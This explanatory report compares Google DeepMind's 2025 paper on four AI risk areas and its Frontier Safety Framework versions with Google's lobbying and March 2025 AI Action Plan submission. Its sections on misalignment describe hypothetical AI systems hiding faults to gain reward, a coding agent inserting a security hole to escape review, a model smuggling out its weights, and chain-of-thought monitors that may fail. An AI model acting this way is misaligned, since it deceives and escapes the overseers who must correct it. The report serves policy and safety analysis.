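# Google DeepMind's four risk areas and Google's policy requests to governments

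## Google, Google DeepMind and how to compare research with lobbying

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and develops the Gemini models used in Google's products. In April 2025 it published a paper on how AI could severely harm humanity. Its researchers divided the risks into four areas: misuse, where a user deliberately uses an AI system to do harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Three weeks earlier, Google had told the White House that AI policymaking had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked for a national law to override state laws on the most capable models, lighter export rules, more electricity for data centres and access to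 data for training.

Both documents came from the same corporate group. It is hard to tell whether they conflict, because a company of Google's size communicates with governments in several ways at once, and some of these are much better evidence of what it wants than others.

### How the companies fit together

Alphabet is Google's publicly traded parent company. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with American securities regulators, describes a collection of businesses of which Google is the largest. Google reports its results in two segments: Google Services, which includes Search, YouTube, Android and advertising, and Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI tools to other organisations. Alphabet groups its other businesses, such as the driverless-car company Waymo, under "Other Bets". Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google.

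Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Observer. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its in-house AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In its accounts, Alphabet places central research on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) at group level, outside Google's two segments.

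Google's policy staff have a separate reporting line. According to the company's *Transparency* page, last updated in February 2026, Karan Bhatia, the head of government affairs and public policy, oversees the American policy team. He works with Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nobody from Google DeepMind appears in that chain. On paper, then, Pichai is the only manager shared by the people who write safety research and those who write to governments.

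### How Google speaks to governments

A formal submission is the best evidence of a company's position because it contains specific requests, made in the company's own name, that anyone can check later, although the government chooses the question. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Google submitted its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) on 13 March. Its rivals also responded, and Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, compared Google's requests with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, business groups and civil-society organisations.

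Executives also write essays and give speeches. In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test frontier models. The essay is very good evidence of what Hassabis wants, but weaker evidence of what Google's lobbyists ask Congress for, unless the company repeats the idea in a submission or someone in Walker's reporting chain takes it up.

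For lobbying in the narrow, legal sense, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to file quarterly reports on the subjects their lobbyists raise with Congress and federal agencies. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which a company representative signed on 20 July, lists dozens of bills, including the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the American Leadership in AI Act. The form has no field for whether the company wants a bill to pass. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes that listing a subject in such filings does not reveal support or opposition.

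Anthropic, like Google, lists the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on export controls, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to crack down harder on chip smuggling, while Google complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. The two companies could be lobbying for opposite outcomes on the bill, and their entries for it would look the same.

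Spending figures don't help on this point either. Alphabet, which files its reports through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, spent $4.13 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It spent $5.3 million in the second, when it paid for 111 lobbyists, according to the advocacy group Issue One. Those totals cover everything Google lobbies on, and its July report covers issues from online advertising to the opioid crisis, so nobody outside the company can work out how much went to AI. Comparing companies is also risky, because the law lets them choose between accounting methods. For the third quarter of 2026, Infobae explains, one watchdog put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia had used a definition from the tax code, and the other two had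 used the one in the lobbying law.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, sent its own comments on the AI Action Plan two days before Google did. TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all appear in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, the company's 2025 list of groups that receive its largest policy contributions. The list is not a reliable guide to Google's own opinions. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. In March 2025 the Center warned the government against rushing to adopt AI and wasting money on "snake oil", while Google was asking the government to buy AI faster. Google says that its support does not endorse a group's whole agenda, and the list gives no amounts, so a reader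 cannot tell a token payment from a large one.

Political donations are the weakest evidence. Google NetPAC, a committee that the company set up in 2006, pools employees' personal money and gives it to candidates. Records posted online by the news outlet NOTUS show that on 7 March 2025 NetPAC gave $5,000 to a campaign committee of each of the three leading House Republicans, Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise and Tom Emmer. This was six days before Google's submission, but it probably means very little. NetPAC's board considers whether a candidate holds a leadership post as well as the candidate's policy stances, and any company with business before Congress has reason to be on good terms with the Speaker.

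Voluntary pledges are an unusual case because the company makes a promise about its own conduct and asks the government for nothing. On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and xAI agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the deal "morally binding". Pledges are still relevant to lobbying, because a government that has a signed promise may feel less need to pass a law. They are decent evidence of which safeguards a company will accept voluntarily, but they don't show that it would accept the same safeguards as a legal duty.

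### Three tests for a policy request

A policy request is a specific thing that Google, its executives or its trade associations ask a government to do or not to do, such as speeding up permits for power lines. Google's statement on its Transparency page that it supports "flexible policies that drive innovation while providing appropriate safeguards" does not count, because no official could tell whether the government had complied with it.

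Three questions then connect a request to a risk.

- **Named:** does the request mention the risk?
- **Addressed:** would the request, if the government granted it, reduce the risk?
- **Binding:** would the request place a legal duty on the companies that develop frontier models?

As a hypothetical example, Google could ask Congress for a law requiring any developer of a frontier model to give a federal laboratory four weeks to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and to withhold the model until the laboratory has reported. Google has never proposed such a law.

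The request counts as naming misuse, though it never uses the word, because a person who builds a weapon with a model's help is the standard case. It addresses misuse only partly. The laboratory would find a dangerous ability before the public could reach it, while the developer still had time to add safeguards. But the law would only require the developer to wait for the report, so a company could read an alarming result, do nothing and release the model the next day. The law would therefore reduce the risk only as far as the developer, or officials and journalists who learned of the result, acted on it. The request is fully binding, because a developer that released a model before the report would be breaking the law.

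The request does little about the other three areas. It doesn't name misalignment and barely touches it, because a tester who asks whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen is not checking whether the model deceives its own developer. It does nothing about mistakes, such as a model unintentionally giving a doctor the wrong dose. It also deserves little credit on structural risks, because the argument that an equal four-week wait would slightly ease the race between developers is a stretch, and the request never mentions that effect.

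If one word were changed so that developers *may* give the laboratory four weeks, the request would name misuse just as clearly but would no longer be binding. It would probably also address the risk less well, because a developer with something to hide could decline. Much of the argument over AI law is about whether developers must do something or may choose to.

Each test can be misapplied. In the first, the mistake is to count words. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* correctly points out that "safety" appears just once in Google's March 2025 submission. But in the same document Google plainly addresses misuse by asking the government to maintain the ability to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. In the third, the mistake is to treat every law as binding. A federal law that displaces state laws binds the states, but it fails the test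 unless it also puts duties on developers.

The second test is the one where reasonable people will disagree, because it requires predicting what a policy would do. The only safeguard is to spell out the mechanism, as with the four-week wait, so that a reader who doubts a step can identify it. The result can also be negative, because a request can make a risk worse.

### Where the comparison can mislead

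Most lobbying leaves no public record of what anyone said. The 1995 Act counts a person as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the client over three months, so a chief executive who attends a few meetings need not register. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability claims in *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* that Google widened this gap by moving its lobbying into a subsidiary, after which its reported spending fell by millions of dollars. Google called the move "a technical change that aligns with how other companies report" and attributed the fall to several causes, including a reorganisation and the pandemic. Whatever the motive, the public record is incomplete, and Google may be asking officials in private for either weaker or tougher rules than it supports in public.

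When a trade association opposes a safety bill, readers can't tell from its letter whether Google led the opposition, went along with it, or argued against it and lost. It is fair to treat the letter as Google's view when the company has made the same request under its own name. Otherwise the letter is the association's view, and at most it is evidence that Google remained a paying member.

The two kinds of document also have different purposes, which may be the most serious difficulty in comparing them. Researchers write a safety paper for other researchers. They try to list everything that could go badly wrong and the technical work that might help, and nobody expects them to propose laws. A submission answers a government's question, and in early 2025 the administration's stated goal for its plan was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. A company could believe everything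 in the paper and still leave most of it out of such a reply, so an omission is weak evidence of indifference.

An omission is still some evidence, because other companies answered the same question. In its reply, Anthropic warned that new models were moving towards abilities that could help people develop biological or cyber weapons. According to Just Security, it also wanted the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models, and establish it in law. Companies evidently had some room to discuss risk, although Platformer found that even Anthropic used the word "safety" only in connection with that institute. A page limit may explain why a risk is missing from one submission, but that explanation is less convincing if the risk is still missing from every submission, speech and pledge almost two years later.

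### Main dates

- **6 February 2025:** The White House invites public comments on an AI Action Plan.
- **13 March 2025:** Google files its 12-page submission.
- **April 2025:** Google DeepMind publishes its paper on the four risk areas.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the finished AI Action Plan.
- **July 2026:** Hassabis proposes a standards body to test frontier models.
- **5 August 2026:** Google announces that Hassabis will give up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind.
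- **29 September 2026:** Google and five other companies sign the White House accord on self-regulation.

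## The four risk areas in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, is more than a hundred pages long and has 30 authors, including Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. It focuses on a demanding version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that someone will build such a system by 2030.

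Google DeepMind's researchers consider only severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks, they prefer to release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. That doesn't work when the first incident could be a catastrophe, so for severe harms they want developers to prepare before there is clear evidence of danger. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. The threshold for severe harm is deliberately vague. A driverless-car crash falls below it, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and human extinction is clearly above it. The researchers leave society to decide which harms between these two count as severe.

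### One power failure in four versions

Shah and colleagues group AI risks by the cause of the harm, and above all by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, whereas many lists group them by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They do this because safeguards against a hostile person differ greatly from safeguards against a hostile AI system. An early diagram gives each area a "key driver of risk". The researchers illustrate mistakes with an AI agent that runs a power grid, and it is easy to imagine the same grid failing in the three other ways.

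In a case of misuse, a hacker asks an AI system to help him break into a power grid's control computers, and it does. The risk arises because "the user is an adversary". To keep such users from dangerous abilities, a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor for suspicious requests, or open the riskiest functions only to vetted customers. The developer also has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can often remove the safeguards with some extra training.

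In a case of misalignment, the people involved all want the power to stay on. But suppose the developer rewarded the agent in training for reporting few faults, and it learned to hide them. It detects that a transmission line is failing but logs it as sound, and the line burns out. Here "the AI is an adversary", and vetting the customers would not have prevented the failure. Shah and colleagues recommend better oversight during training, with AI systems helping people check other systems' work. As a second line of defence, they would treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company, limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

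In the paper's own version, the agent makes a mistake. It overloads the power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Perhaps the engineer who noticed the problem told a colleague and never typed it in. Nobody has bad intentions, and the risk arises because the "real world is complex".

In the structural version, the blackout takes years to develop. A dozen power companies each hand their planning to AI agents, and each agent properly saves its owner money by keeping slightly less capacity in reserve. By the tenth winter the region has almost no reserve left, and the whole grid fails one cold evening. If one company had refused to cut its reserve, it would have lost customers to the other eleven and the grid would have failed anyway. A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented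 the harm. The driver is "incentives, culture, etc."

To count as severe harm in any of the four versions, a blackout would have to be something like a failure across a continent for months. A blackout of a few hours would not count, because blackouts happen regularly.

The border between misalignment and mistakes needs the most care because it depends on what an AI system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if the reason for it was in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, and as a mistake if the reason was in the outside world. A lending model that is biased against a minority group is therefore misaligned, even if it has nothing like a plan, because the bias is in the model. A chatbot that jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so has made a mistake. In the grid example, the case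 would start to look like misalignment if researchers could find the agent's awareness of the weak line in its internal activations, even if the agent could not have put that awareness into words.

The paper's definition of misalignment covers much more than the rebellious machines of films. This matters when comparing the paper with Google's lobbying, because a law against biased lending software would address misalignment as the paper defines it, although it would have little to do with severe harm.

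The researchers also warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

### The kind of misalignment that worries the researchers most

Within misalignment, Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and it deliberately takes power away from people to achieve that goal. In the meantime, it can behave well during tests.

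The paper gives the example of a system that writes software. Human programmers review its work, and it earns a reward for every change they put into use. It learns to pursue getting changes into use, which is slightly different from writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then slips in a security hole that later lets it publish code without review.

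This requires three things. The training signal has to be flawed in a way that rewards cheating (specification gaming). The system has to learn the wrong goal from among several that fit its training equally well (goal misgeneralisation). And it has to be capable enough to plan. The researchers consider planning ability very likely to arise as models improve, and flawed rewards very common. They are much less sure that a system would learn a harmful long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and in April 2025 they had not yet seen it happen. They therefore lacked a crucial piece of evidence for the danger they feared most, and a company arguing against early regulation could point this out.

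### Why the paper leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues develop a strategy only for misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they think these are manageable, and structural risks because they think these are too much for a developer to manage.

Their case on mistakes is that engineers already know how to stop honest errors from becoming disasters, and that defences strong enough to stop a deliberate attacker should stop an accident too. They concede that severe harm from human error is rare partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They also suggest four precautions:

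- make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information;
- keep AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, as American and Chinese leaders have affirmed for the use of nuclear weapons;
- pass each action through a "shield" that checks whether it is safe, as one AI system for cooling data centres did;
- introduce systems in stages, as with self-driving cars.

All this depends on people taking the precautions. The full chapter on risk areas, unlike the summary at the front of the paper, names two settings where severe harm is more plausible. The first is original research, where an AI system could invent something terrible without realising it. The researchers mention "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which such a system might have developed without knowing the danger if scientists had not already warned about it.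 The second is war, where competitive pressure could lead armies to deploy AI despite the risks. A resulting military accident would be a mistake by definition, but the rivalry that caused it would be structural, so it would involve two areas that the strategy leaves out.

Structural risks are "a much bigger category", and the researchers expect each one to need its own approach. These risks would often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone, and people may first need a political debate about what counts as a solution. The researchers' examples include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, surveillance that helps dictatorships last, and a public that takes its moral advice from a single assistant. Another is a gradual loss of control, as people hand more and more political and economic decisions to AI systems. If an AI system seized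 control instead, that would be a case of misalignment.

The researchers say technical work can help indirectly to some extent. A regulator can require models to follow a loosely worded standard only if developers know how to train them to do so, and alignment research could teach developers how.

A paper about technical methods can reasonably leave out structural risks, but that doesn't mean the risks are small. If new institutions could fix these problems and a developer can't, a company that believed the paper would need government action most on structural risks.

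The four risk areas closely resemble an older division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure, from a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which cites the essay in its section on structural risks. That citation is the only explicit link between the two. The 2025 list is roughly the same, except that it splits accidents by whether the AI system "knew" it was causing harm.

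### What the researchers want from other companies and from governments

Shah and colleagues call their technical proposals "only half of the picture". The other half is governance, which they describe as "equally if not more important" in their section on limitations.

The researchers reason that if one company blocks hackers and its rival doesn't, the hackers will use the rival's model. If one careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. They warn of "a potential race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures", which is like the power companies trimming their reserves. By the paper's definition, this race is a structural risk, an area the researchers set aside, but their strategy for misuse only works if somebody deals with it.

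The paper asks only for a broad consensus on standards and best practices, though, and companies could reach one without any new law. The request is also too vague to count as a policy request.

The researchers share some of the lobbyists' concerns about regulation, and some passages of the paper would fit into Google's lobbying. In the introduction they warn that premature regulation can often backfire, and they cite studies finding that airline deregulation brought significant economic benefits without making flying less safe. In a chapter on the benefits of AGI they argue that anyone who wants to forgo those benefits needs significant evidence, and they recommend a cost-benefit analysis wherever their own safety measures would limit those benefits. They exempt severe harms from this wait-and-see attitude, so the paper doesn't argue against regulating the worst risks.

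### How the Frontier Safety Framework turns risks into thresholds

Google DeepMind applies the paper's misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing its models and adding safeguards. The laboratory first works out how a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. It calls that minimum a Critical Capability Level. It tests its models with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert below the critical level to leave time to react. When a model triggers the alert, the laboratory draws up a response plan, which usually means protecting the model's weights from theft and limiting what users can get the model to do.

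Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website, the latest from April 2026.

| Version | Misuse thresholds | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | Left for future work |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; AI research | Two thresholds for deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Two thresholds, "illustrative only"; AI research becomes a separate area |
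| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | As in 3.0, plus a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | One lower threshold, in a joint area with AI research |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is almost entirely about misuse. It treats even the threshold for autonomy, a model's ability to rent computers and run copies of itself, as a risk of somebody misusing such a model. It mentions AI systems "acting adversarially against humans" only in a list of possible additions.

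Google DeepMind made that addition nine months later in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which sets two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the laboratory can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. The safeguard at that level is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the higher threshold the monitor is no longer enough, and the framework promises only future work on safeguards. In a post about the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term if models kept getting better at this kind of reasoning.

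The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made both misalignment thresholds "illustrative only", with no criteria for how much risk is acceptable. But its thresholds for AI research now covered misalignment as well, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model that speeds up AI research could act in ways nobody directed, and the company would probably build it into its own development work. Google DeepMind therefore began to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale use of such models inside the company as well as before public release.

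The same version introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. It applies to a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, if this would reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind still calls this threshold exploratory.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* restored a formal process for misalignment. Once a model crosses the threshold, the laboratory periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. The threshold's wording is nearly identical to that of the old lower threshold, about a model that might significantly undermine human control, but it now belongs to a new class of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework drops the old higher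 threshold, for models that the monitor can't catch. The critical levels for AI research now have to cover severe misalignment, but a model could conceivably become hard to monitor before it became highly capable at AI research.

Over the four versions, the thresholds also became harder for an outsider to check. In 2024, a model met the biological weapons threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Since September 2025, the equivalent threshold has been help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which somebody has to estimate. Flynn and colleagues present the new definitions as a way to reserve the strictest safeguards for the most critical threats, which is a fair aim.

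Google DeepMind's commitment to pause also became narrower. In 2024, it promised to pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached the warning stage before its safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a pause. Under version 3.1, a model that has crossed a misuse threshold can continue in development and internal use without the safeguards against misuse, as long as the laboratory judges the model's weights secure enough.

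The framework makes some allowance for the race to the bottom. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe to release, it may consider what rival models can already do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, it can reason that one more such model adds little risk. That is logical for a single company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind more or less admits the problem, since it believes its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

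None of the four versions has a threshold for mistakes. Version 3.1 says structural risks are likely to grow as models speed up AI research, but the safeguards it prescribes are still to protect the weights and control how people use the model. Neither would do much to help a society that could not keep up with the pace of change.

The framework is also voluntary. Google DeepMind writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it only "aims" to tell governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security, but finds the section on governance thin and external accountability limited. The criticism is fair, because version 2.0 named the internal councils that would approve a response plan, whereas the governance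 section of version 3.1 is one paragraph and names nobody. In 2025, critics had already accused Google of breaking a voluntary safety promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Can misuse and misalignment be kept apart?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) doubt that a developer can work on misuse and misalignment separately, because progress on one may worsen the other. A misaligned AGI might seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what people want, even when they want something terrible. A dictator could not build a regime on an AI system that ignored his orders, so the worst kinds of misuse require a fairly well-aligned system. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

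They don't take this as a reason to give up on alignment. They think the degree of conflict depends on the technique, and they recommend methods that limit what an AI system can do whatever its goals, together with good governance. They admit that parts of the argument are speculative, and it assumes an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity.

Shah and colleagues partly answer this through their definitions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. In the Google DeepMind paper, only the developer's intent matters, so a model that refuses to help a user build a weapon because its developer wants it to refuse is aligned. Improving this kind of alignment would reduce misuse by ordinary customers, but it would not protect against someone who steals the weights and retrains the model.

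Harmful manipulation shows how misuse and misalignment overlap in practice. The framework treats it as misuse by someone who wants to manipulate others. But in March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that measured a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its success, and compared models with and without explicit steering. A model that manipulated people without being asked to would be misaligned on the paper's definition, and a threshold that covers only misuse would not obviously apply to it.

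A harder problem is that the definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intentions. If a developer, or a government giving it orders, deliberately used AI to seize power, the harm would match the developer's intent and so would fit neither definition. It could hardly be a mistake, and it would not be a structural risk either, because the paper reserves that term for harms that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues note that AI may concentrate power in whoever controls it, but they mention this as one way AI makes misuse worse. They never claimed that their list was complete, so the gap is not a contradiction, but it leaves Google's own possible misconduct outside the scheme. The closest the framework comes to covering it is a passage in version 3.1 on employees who might misuse a model, where Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions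 sufficient.

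## Google's March 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan

When Google filed its comments, Washington was moving from a cautious AI policy to one of "full-throttle acceleration", in the words of Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The White House had invited comments on, among other things, how to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the official archive of the consultation, holds 10,068 replies. OpenAI filed on the same day as Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025).

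Google put its requests under three headings: investing in AI, using it in government, and promoting "pro-innovation" approaches abroad. Investment takes up about half of the 12-page submission. Google also published a summary on its blog.

### Energy, exports and research

Google began with energy and called a possible lack of new supply "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines, closer links between regional grids, government help to reduce the risk of investing in new power generation, and training for construction workers.

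On exports, Google accepted that controls could support national security if the government "carefully crafted" them. It objected to the AI Diffusion rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration, and promised a longer analysis by 15 May. It also asked for stronger enforcement, with more money and better tools, including AI software to catch smugglers, for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That would make it harder for a hostile state to get advanced chips.

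The part on research is the first to deal with a risk from AI. Most of it concerns funding, computing power and data for scientists, but Google also asked the government to encourage partnerships with its national laboratories on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Weapons scientists at these laboratories can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is wrong or would help somebody build one, which an AI developer can't easily do. The partnerships are a real safety measure, but the same paragraph also contains two requests that would help Google's business. Google asked the government to make it easier for security agencies to use commercial computing, and to release datasets that would be "helpful for commercial training".

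### The federal framework

Google's submission has two sentences on preempting state laws on frontier models and ten on the review of patents. Google called frontier AI a federal matter and asked for "a unified national framework" that would protect national security and let innovation thrive. It did not say what the framework should require of developers, so it is unclear whether it would be stricter or much weaker than the state laws it replaced.

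Google wanted copyright, privacy and patent law to leave room for AI training. It said copyright exceptions should let companies train on publicly available material without negotiating with its owners, and privacy laws should exempt public information. It also said the Patent Office should keep a procedure that lets companies challenge patents granted by mistake. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported Google's position on copyright in its own comments.

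Google proposed regulating AI applications sector by sector, noting that autocorrect is less dangerous than a healthcare tool in an emergency room. It wanted governments to build on existing rules, "intervening directly only where demonstrably necessary". This is compatible with the safety paper's wait-and-see approach to lesser harms, but Google proposed no separate rule for severe harms, for which the researchers wanted developers to prepare in advance.

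In the last part of the framework, Google said it expected AI to bring "important shifts in the future of work" and asked for wider access to training and easier immigration for AI specialists.

### The government as a customer

Google opposed most new mandates on AI, but it asked policymakers to require open data standards across the government's cloud systems and to make agencies reuse a product's existing security approvals. It also suggested action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". These measures would apply to agencies and their software suppliers. They would also help companies trying to win government business from established rivals, which could include Google, since it sells cloud services.

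Two other requests relate to misuse and mistakes. Google proposed that the government share more information with industry about threats, including the use of AI by criminals and hostile states, and that the two do joint research on securing chips and data centres. It also recommended keeping the existing risk-management guidelines for national-security uses of AI, which restrict some uses, set minimum precautions for high-impact ones and require agencies to keep track of the AI they use. The guidelines dated from the Biden administration, whose AI policies the new government was dismantling, so Google had little to gain politically by defending them.

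Google weakened the point a little by also asking agencies not to impose special requirements "just because a system includes AI components". The request is reasonable for a spelling checker, and it allowed for guidelines on risks specific to a given use. But an official who disliked the precautions could cite it as a reason to drop them.

### International standards, testing and liability

Most of what Google said about frontier models is in the submission's last three pages, under a heading on promoting American approaches abroad. Google noted "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" and concluded that the government should do more to secure American leadership and national security. It wanted officials to identify which abilities of the most capable models could threaten national security, and to develop protocols and safeguards with industry.

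The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, would take the lead on four things:

- voluntary technical evaluations for "major AI risks";
- guidelines for responsible scaling, meaning stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and for security;
- research on safety benchmarks and on safeguards such as tamper-proofing;
- help for private companies that evaluate AI.

Internationally, Google proposed that friendly countries share risk thresholds and adopt a norm of "home government" testing, which it described as "test once, run everywhere". A developer would show that it had worked with its own government on narrow, rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the result. A good test by people with access to secret information may well be better than several poor ones. But if the home government's test is voluntary and misses something, no other government would be able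 to catch it.

Google also asked for limits on developers' responsibilities to others. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should be responsible for that step, and that developers often can't see how customers use their models. Developers do lack that information when a customer downloads a model or builds it into its own product. This is less true of a chatbot that the developer runs itself, because the developer can use the monitoring and vetting that Shah and colleagues recommend. Google made no exception for this case, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

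Google supported model cards, which are short public documents that describe a model and its tests, but opposed any duty to reveal trade secrets or details that could help people get round a model's safeguards. It favoured voluntary standards for watermarks and labels on AI-generated images and video. It closed by discussing foreign regulation, writing that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models".

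Google's 12-page submission never mentions misalignment or loss of control by name. It uses the word "alignment" once, about governments agreeing on risk thresholds. Google came closest with the phrases "major AI risks" and "responsible scaling", which officials could have read broadly, and with a remark that developers should document "mechanisms for human oversight" for the businesses that use their models. By then Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had covered deceptive alignment for five weeks. The submission has ten sentences on patents, so Google had room to address misalignment too.

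### How the requests score

The table shows the results of the three tests for each request. The words after "named" or "not named" describe the request's likely effect on the risk, and a dash means the request has no clear connection to the risk.

| Request | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, power lines and grid investment | – | – | – | Not named; could speed up the race | No |
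| Lighter export rules, stronger enforcement | Not named; mixed | – | – | – | No; eases duties |
| Research with national laboratories | Named; helps | – | – | – | No |
| Preemption of state laws on frontier models | Not named; depends on the federal law | Not named; depends on the federal law | Not named; depends on the federal law | – | No; removes duties |
| Access to training data, patent review | – | – | – | – | No |
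| Rules by sector | – | – | Implied; helps, mostly with lesser harms | – | No; binds those who use AI |
| Training for workers | – | – | – | Named as "shifts"; helps a little | No |
| Open standards in government computing | – | – | – | Named as reliance on old suppliers; helps a little | No; binds agencies and suppliers |
| Sharing information on threats | Named; helps | – | – | – | No |
| Keeping risk-management guidelines | – | Not named; may catch biased systems | Implied; helps | – | No; binds agencies |
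| Federal evaluations and guidelines for frontier models | Named; helps | Not named; might help | – | – | No; voluntary |
| Shared thresholds, "home government" tests | Named; mixed | – | – | Not named; helps a little | No |
| No liability for customers' misuse | Named; could worsen | – | – | – | No; limits liability |
| Narrower disclosure rules | Named; mixed | Not named; could worsen | – | – | No; limits duties |
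| Standards for labelling AI content | Named; helps a little | – | – | – | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Disclosure gets "mixed" under misuse because a detailed report on a model's safeguards can help both outsiders checking them and hackers trying to get past them. It scores worse on misalignment because outsiders who know less about a model's training and tests are less likely to notice that it has learned the wrong goal. Shared thresholds earn some credit on structural risks because a developer has less reason to cut corners if it knows its foreign rivals face the same limits. Google didn't make that argument, and the credit would disappear if the thresholds were voluntary and rivals ignored them.

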